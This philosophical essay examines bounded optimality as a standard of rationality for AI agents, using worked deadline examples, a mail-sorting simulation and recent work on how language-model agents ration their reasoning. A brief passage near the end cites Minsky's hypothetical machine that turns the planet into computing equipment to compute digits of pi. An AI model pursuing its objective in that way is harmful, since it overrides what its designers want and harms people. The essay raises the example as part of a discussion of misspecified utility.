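Russell and Subramanian object that perfect rationality "imposes fundamentally unsatisfiable requirements", which resembles an appeal to "ought implies can", though they never mention the principle. They complain that an unattainable goal left AI theory with little to offer the people who build systems. They cite Cherniak only in passing, for setting lower bounds on the reasoning powers of a rational agent, and they fault Simon's work on satisficing for providing no general prescriptive framework. Russell later came closer to the principle in *Defining Intelligence* (2017), where he recalled looking for a definition of intelligence that "would necessarily have a solution".

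Any argument from "ought implies can" to bounded optimality is therefore a reconstruction. It might run as follows:

1. A designer ought to give an agent a certain agent function only if some program on the agent's architecture produces it.
2. In most environments of interest, no program on the architecture produces f_opt.
3. So in those environments it is not true that the designer ought to give the agent f_opt.

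The "ought" in this argument applies to the designer. This fits Russell and Subramanian's reason for applying the standard to programs, which is that designers control programs, while actions and computations are only what programs generate.

Like any argument from "ought implies can", this one only removes a requirement. To reach bounded optimality, we also need the premise that the designer ought to choose the feasible program with the highest expected utility. This is the classical rule applied to programs instead of actions.

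The standard excuses an agent for its architecture but not for its program, much as Thorstad excuses people for a small working memory but not for a bad rule of thumb. This line is easier to draw for a computer than for a person, because an engineer can usually say what the hardware is. But the engineer can also buy more memory. Horvitz treats a faster processor as another resource that can be bought, and his later web page *Bounded optimality* states that different sets of constraints define different classes of bounded optimality. Feasibility therefore depends partly on what the designer chooses to hold fixed, as Carr argued about "ought" in general.

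Russell also makes the stronger claim that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system. He asks what an agent is supposed to do if it cannot calculate what it is supposed to do, and concludes that the question has no answer. This seems to go too far, because f_opt is well defined in the 1995 framework and specifies an action for every situation. We can still use it to evaluate actions, like the chess annotator's standard, even if it is useless for guiding the agent.

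### Three rules and a deadline

To find bounded optimal programs and prove that they are optimal, Russell and Subramanian turn to a very simple agent. It faces a series of separate problems and ends each one by taking an action. Each of its rules takes a certain time to run and then recommends an action of a certain expected quality. A program is a list of rules to run in order. When time is up, the agent acts on the best recommendation so far.

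In their example, rule 1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, rule 2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and rule 3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. If the agent always has 4 seconds, the best program runs rule 1, the only one that finishes. With 6 seconds, the best program runs rule 2, and with 8 seconds, it runs rule 3. More generally, by their Theorem 1, no program with a fixed deadline does better than running the single best rule that finishes in time.

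Theorem 2 covers cases with no deadline in which each second of running time lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, as when a taxi is waiting. The best program is then the single rule with the highest quality minus time penalty. At a penalty of 0.05 per second, rule 3 is worth 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, compared with 0.25 for rule 2 and 0.10 for rule 1.

Suppose instead that the agent doesn't know when the deadline will come. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent receives a signal when it does.

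| Program | Finishing times | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 2 s | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Rule 2 | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Rule 3 | 7 s | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Rules 1, 2 | 2 s, 7 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Rules 1, 2, 3 | 2 s, 7 s, 14 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

Rule 3 gives the best answers but is not the best program, because 70 percent of the time the deadline arrives before it finishes. Three programs in the table tie for first place, so a bounded optimal program need not be unique. Running rule 1 before rule 2 provides a fallback answer of quality 0.2 during the 5 seconds that rule 2 is running, which raises expected quality by 0.1. It also delays rule 2 by 2 seconds, which lowers expected quality by the same amount. If rule 1 had a quality of 0.3, running it first would raise expected quality to 0.30, and rule 2 alone would no longer be optimal.

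A perfectly rational agent could take the action that rule 3 recommends without waiting for rule 3 to run, and so score at least 0.7. An agent that had to run the rules but knew each deadline in advance could pick the right rule every time and average 0.37. Bounded optimality doesn't fault an agent for falling short of either figure, because scoring 0.7 would require instant computation and averaging 0.37 would require advance knowledge of the deadlines, which the agent doesn't have.

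A bounded optimal program does at least as well as its rivals on average, but it can do worse than any of them on a particular occasion. In the example, rule 2 alone is bounded optimal, yet it has no answer ready half the time. If the deadline comes after 3 seconds, it scores nothing, while an agent that settled for rule 1 would score 0.2. This conflicts with the survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), which says that bounded optimality ensures a solution at the desired time, with at least as much utility as a boundedly rational agent would achieve.

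With many rules, trying every list to find the best program would be impractical. Russell and Subramanian show that some optimal list always has its rules in increasing order of quality, so we only need to decide which rules to include. For 40 rules, that still leaves 2^40 possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. Theorem 3 gives a much faster method for deadlines with any known probability distribution. It builds a table of the best lists that end with each rule at each possible time, and the work grows with the rules' total running time multiplied by the square of the number of rules. If the 40 rules take 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, that product is about 1.3 million.

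### Sorting mail

Russell and Subramanian tried the method on a simulated mail sorter, which reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The deadline for each letter is the arrival of the next one, and the machine puts any letter it hasn't read by then in a reject bin. An actual sorter of the time used a single neural network on a chip, and they used the simulation to test whether a sequence of networks would do better.

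They assumed a stock of 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds and an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t) for a network that runs for t seconds. On this assumption a one-second network reads 59 percent of zip codes correctly, a two-second network 83 percent and a five-second network 99 percent. They compared four policies:

- the bounded optimal sequence of networks
- the best single network
- the network whose running time equals the average gap between letters
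- a network slow enough to be accurate but fast enough to finish 90 percent of the time

The optimal sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate the sequence achieved about 7 percent more utility per second than the network, with no extra computing power. The two rules of thumb were less dependable. Matching the average gap worked as well as the best single network when letters arrived every 2 seconds or faster, but far worse when the average gap was more than 5 seconds. The 90 percent rule did poorly when letters came quickly but caught up when they came more slowly.

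The sequence must do at least as well as the best single network, because a single network counts as a sequence of length one. The simulation shows how large the advantage is under an accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian chose for convenience. The sequence is optimal only among programs built from these 40 networks, so a chip that could run other software might have a better program.

In a second test, the average gap between letters stayed at 20 seconds while the spread around it increased. The optimal sequence performed about equally well throughout, and its lead over the best single network widened. A sequence that starts with a fast network usually has a usable reading even if the next letter comes early, when a machine running only one slow network would have none.

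## Does bounded optimality pass its own test?

Russell and Subramanian could find the best sequence for the mail sorter because they had a list of 40 networks and knew the speed and accuracy of each. The designer of a chess program has no such list, and there are far too many possible programs to test, even for an 8-megabyte computer. One of them must be the best, but Russell and Subramanian write that they are "not yet ready to announce" which.

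The main objection to bounded optimality as a feasible standard is that the designer may have no way of finding the best program, even though the machine can run it.

### A program that nobody can find

Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, accepts bounded optimality as the right goal for agent design but still raises the objection. Das expects that designing a bounded optimal agent will be extremely hard for any reasonably complex problem, and proving an agent optimal may be hard too. Das writes that the burden of rationality has moved from the agent to the designer, "but the burden still exists".

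Das gives the example of Mary, who sees a set of numbers, predicts whether a hidden value is 0 or 1, and then learns the answer. She does this 100 times and gets one unit of utility for each correct prediction. Updating all her probabilities after every round would take too much computation. She could use any of several well-known learning algorithms instead, but none is clearly the best across domains, even if we specify her computing resources exactly.

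A second difficulty is that a program is optimal only for a particular range of environments, and the designer may be wrong about what the agent will face. Das recommends testing agents on problems as close as possible to those they will meet in use, but even realistic tests can't guarantee that the problems won't change later. The range also has to include all of an agent's tasks. An assistant that holds conversations, orders food and buys plane tickets might be the best program for the three together without being the best at any of them.

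Whether bounded optimality satisfies "ought implies can" depends on whose abilities count. If only the machine's abilities count, the standard satisfies the principle automatically, because it compares only programs the machine can run. But the machine doesn't choose its program, so it can't use the standard as advice. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* argues that rationality is best seen as a property of the relationship between an agent and a designer. If the designer's abilities count, the standard satisfies the principle only when she can find the best program the machine can run.

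In one sense the designer can always install the bounded optimal program, since she can type in any program that fits in memory. But in that sense the chess player with ten seconds left can also make the winning move, because she can physically move the piece. If the player is excused because she doesn't know which move wins, the designer is also excused when she doesn't know which program is best. "Install the bounded optimal program" therefore fails as a directive in most realistic cases, for the same reason as "find the winning move". Bounded optimality can still serve as a standard for evaluating the program she installed.

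Das proposes using the best known program, the one we would choose if we had to hand control of our own behavior to an artificial agent. A designer can follow this advice, but the standard is much weaker than bounded optimality, because the best known program may be poor if few people have looked for a better one. It does keep a useful part of bounded optimality, since a designer can often tell which of two programs has the higher expected utility on the same machine without knowing how far either is from the best.

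### Settling for nearly optimal

Several results in the 1995 paper reduce what a designer has to do, though the paper does not discuss the objection in these terms. Finding the exact best list of rules can take too long even for the paper's simple agents. A rounded version of the method in Theorem 3 finds, in a reasonable time, a list as close to the best as the designer likes.

Theorem 7 covers a designer who has no stock of rules and must obtain them by machine learning. For each possible running time, a learning algorithm finds a rule whose quality is within ε of the best rule with that running time. The designer estimates the quality of each learned rule to within ε_q, and then uses the estimates to choose a program l. With high probability,

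V(l_opt, M, E) − V(l, M, E) ≤ ε + 2ε_q.

If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. Up to 0.02 of this arises because the learned rules are worse than the best ones. The estimates can also be 0.01 too low for the best list of learned rules and 0.01 too high for the list the designer picks instead. If the best program would score 0.25, the designer's program scores at least 0.21.

Each learned rule misses its target with probability at most δ, and each estimate with probability at most δ_q. By Theorem 7, the bound holds with probability greater than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in the best program. This seems too optimistic. The designer chooses among all the learned rules, so one badly overrated rule can lead her to choose a worse program even if the best program doesn't contain that rule. The proof works if m is the total number of learned rules. With 40 learned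 rules and δ = δ_q = 0.0001, the bound then holds with probability at least 99.2 percent. By a standard statistical inequality, about 50,000 fresh test letters would make the mail sorter's estimates accurate and reliable enough.

So a designer can sometimes come provably close to the optimum without being told the best rules. But the theorem measures her loss only against other lists of rules of the same kind, and a different sort of program might do far better. It also assumes that she knows the running times and the distribution of deadlines, and that a suitable learning algorithm exists. Russell and Subramanian present the theorem mainly as an illustration, and concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when the space of programs is larger.

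### Why four times the speed?

Asymptotic bounded optimality relaxes the standard further. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms. They consider a sorting method whose running time grows as n log n to be better than one whose time grows as n², but they don't regard a small saving on each step as a real advance. Russell and Subramanian extend this tolerance to agents. In the average-case version, a program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there is a constant k such that, for every rival program l′,

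V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E),

where kM is the machine M with k times the speed or k times the memory. The worst-case version compares the lowest values that programs achieve in environments of equal complexity, and a single k must work for all environments above some level of complexity.

The definition sets no limit on k. A chess program that takes 10^50 times too long to find the right move satisfies the average-case version with k = 10^50. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that meets the definition "unless k were enormous", so in practice someone has to decide how large a k is acceptable.

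Their most useful result is a universal program that works with a modest k for any pattern of deadlines. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best programs for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the best answer found so far. With the three rules from the earlier example (quality 0.2 in 2 seconds, 0.5 in 5 seconds and 0.7 in 7 seconds), it runs as follows.

| Deadline | Best program | Finishes on original machine | Finishes at four times the speed |
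|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | none | – | – |
| 2 s | Rule 1 | 2 s | 0.5 s |
| 4 s | Rule 1 | 4 s | 1 s |
| 8 s | Rule 3 | 11 s | 2.75 s |

Suppose again that the actual deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. On the original machine, rule 3 finishes too late to help, so the universal program scores only 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the best list. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program scores about 0.55. Comparing that with the list's 0.25 favors the universal program, since the best list would also improve on the faster machine, to about 0.58. But a shortfall of about 4 percent is small for a program whose designer didn't need to know when deadlines tend to fall.

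In this example, rule 2 alone has an answer after 5 seconds on the original machine, and the universal program has nothing as good until 11 seconds. A machine 2.2 times as fast would therefore be enough for the universal program never to be behind any list on the original machine. The general guarantee needs a factor of four because the timing can be less favorable. If the best rule takes 1,025 seconds, it just misses the 1,024-second deadline, so the universal program may not match it until the program for 2,048 seconds has finished. By then the universal program may have run for 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095 seconds, nearly four times as long as the rule.

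The designer still has to find a good program for each fixed deadline. If those programs are only asymptotically optimal, the factor of four multiplies whatever extra speed they need. The universal program also needs a stopping condition. A signal at the deadline is enough, but if there is no deadline and delay makes the result less valuable, the designer must set the quality level at which the program stops. This is Simon's satisficing again, and the right level depends on how much value is lost by waiting.

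### Deciding how to decide

In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) describes a regress that threatens any theory that takes into account the time and effort of thinking. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement must also decide how to make that decision, perhaps by a rule of thumb or with a spreadsheet. Choosing between these methods takes thought too, so she must decide how to choose, and so on without end.

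Some theorists define a limit of all these problems and use its solution to settle the ones below it. Thorstad doubts that agents with limited minds face such a problem. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping at some level and taking a satisfactory option. Thorstad replies that even a satisficer needs a threshold and a search order, and can deliberate about both. Thorstad thinks the problems are separate and each can have its own solution. People probably face only the first few, because they can't deliberate at higher levels. The best solution to a twelfth-order problem may be to do nothing.

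Bounded optimality removes the regress from the agent, which just runs its program. The program's expected utility already reflects the time it spends on metareasoning. Russell described this as stepping "outside the agent" in a 1997 essay that Das quotes.

The designer still has to decide how long to look for a better program, and how long to think about that. Das argues that it is more reasonable to ask this of a designer once than of an agent at every decision. For example, if another month of searching loses 10,000 units of utility and improves each decision by 0.01 units, the gains make up for the loss after a million decisions. A mail sorter handling six letters a minute would reach that number in about 116 days. But the designer can't know beforehand that the month will produce this improvement, so she still faces a regress of her own.

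### How designers of AI agents proceed

A language-model agent faces a version of the mail sorter's problem whenever it can reason for longer before acting. *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) traces current work on such choices to Russell and Subramanian and to early research on metareasoning. Models may not make these choices well by default. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) concludes that reasoning models fail to ration their computation across questions.

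*PORA* (2026) describes an agent that learns whether to give itself a short or a long reasoning allowance before each action. The method estimates the value of the longer allowance by comparing both from the same point in a task, with the same policy for all later steps. The comparison covers the quality of the final result and the processing that follows. In all six settings with complete comparison runs, the agent did better than one that always used the short allowance. On code and mathematics, it matched or beat the same agent when it always used the long allowance, with 50.6 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) from the acting model on code and 31.2 percent fewer model requests on mathematics.

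These results show that the learned policy has a better trade-off between quality and resource use than the two fixed policies, but not that it is optimal, because there are many other policies to compare. With two possible allowances at each of 20 steps, there are 2^20, or about a million, fixed sequences, and there are even more policies if the agent's choice can depend on what it observes.

In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) study a model that must divide a fixed token budget among several problems. They treat this as a knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space. They first train the model to predict how much reasoning a problem needs and decide whether to attempt it, then use reinforcement learning to improve its decisions under the budget. The knapsack formulation defines the optimum exactly, but this training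 does not guarantee that the model reaches it.

The metareasoning agent in *Thinking Before Thinking* also improved results without a proof of optimality. It kept improving over budget ranges where direct control often leveled off, and its judgments of its own work were more accurate than the confidence of the processes that produced it. All this is close to Das's recommendation to build the best program one can and test it against the alternatives.

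### Can the best program act irrationally?

A chess program that never considers giving up its queen may be bounded optimal and still miss an easy win. Thorstad discusses a similar puzzle about people. A traveler looks for a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She books the first one she finds, which barely meets her standards, after passing up an excellent $100 room because it was six miles away. Her choice looks irrational even though her method was sensible. The economist Frank Knight accepted this paradox in 1921, writing that the rational thing is to be irrational when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort.

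Thorstad considers three ways to avoid Knight's conclusion. One is to count an action as rational if it results from a rational procedure. Thorstad calls this indirection and finds it in Simon. On this view, the traveler's booking and the chess program's blunder are both rational.

Thorstad objects that this merges assessments we need to keep separate. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a policy of usually accepting them may be rational, and this may be one of the errors it allows. The answer is still a mistake, and so is a bet on it. Indirection implies that both the answer and the bet are rational if the policy was.

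A second approach, weakening, is to count an action as rational if it is good enough. Thorstad discusses the philosopher Michael Slote's example of a home seller who could get a higher price with no extra delay or risk, but asks for less because the lower price is satisfactory. Thorstad finds it hard to see how turning down free money could be rational. People who learn they have booked the wrong room also tend to want to change it, which would make little sense if a satisfactory choice needed no correction.

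Thorstad's other objection to weakening is less convincing. In his example, a mother who is busy keeping her family fed borrows too much, and the family loses its home. Thorstad argues that her family can blame her, so she must have acted irrationally. But many people would not blame her, and Feldman and Conee's example of the paranoid man suggests that judgments of rationality and blame need not match.

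Thorstad's own answer, level separation, applies a maximizing standard separately to actions and to ways of deciding. A booking is rational if no other booking has higher expected utility, and satisficing is rational if no other way of deciding does, once we count the time and effort each takes. The traveler therefore decided rationally but made an irrational booking. Thorstad adds that the assessment of how the traveler decided usually deserves at least as much emphasis as the assessment of the booking.

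If this is right, bounded optimality is a good standard for programs but doesn't replace expected utility as a standard for actions. The chess program can be the best one available and still move irrationally when it misses the win. This contradicts Russell, who holds that for a bounded system we can ask only which configuration will do best on average. Level separation seems to better explain what people say about mistakes. A player who sees the win after the game says she should have played it, even if she is happy with how she uses her time.

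But level separation does not make the maximizing standard for actions feasible. Thorstad can say that the winning move was available because the player was free to make it, but in that loose sense of "can", the designer can also type in the best program. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests instead that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and what it can do. Missing the win might then count as correct. This standard leaves open how good a decision has to be to count as reasonable, the question bounded optimality answers for programs.

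### Poor machines and bad goals

Russell and Subramanian call bounded optimality a "machine-dependent standard", so even a very poor machine can host an optimal agent. If a machine can run only one program, that program is bounded optimal however badly it performs.

The obvious reply is that the standard assesses the program, not the machine. The same measure of value can also compare machines. The best list of the three rules scores 0.25 on the original machine and about 0.58 on one four times as fast, so a buyer can weigh the gain of about 0.33 per decision against the price.

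Machine dependence causes more trouble when nobody knows exactly what the machine is. Russell notes that many researchers now reinterpret human irrationality as bounded optimality. With enough assumptions, he says, they can show that people's mistakes come from a program well suited to the brain's limits. Das suggests that some simple human heuristics may be optimal for the brain as a whole because they free its resources for other problems. Das may be right, but a theorist who can choose the limits after seeing the behavior can make almost any behavior look optimal, so a claim of this kind is informative only if there is independent evidence for the limits.

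The standard also takes the utility function as given. A program for defrauding pensioners could be bounded optimal if its designer valued stolen money. Classical decision theory has the same gap, since it too assesses how well an agent pursues its goals, not whether they are good. Russell thinks the main risk from AI comes from very competent machines that achieve their objectives with results people turn out not to want. He cites Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that converts the planet into computing equipment to calculate as many digits of pi as possible.

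Whether that machine's program is bounded optimal depends on which utility function we use. It may be optimal if utility is the number of digits, but it does terribly at what its designers wanted. The assigned utility can also differ from what the designers want in ordinary cases. If the designer of a mail sorter assigns a utility of zero to both a rejected letter and a misdirected one, the best program will never reject a letter when it has a guess, however unreliable, even though the post office might prefer to have a clerk read the address.
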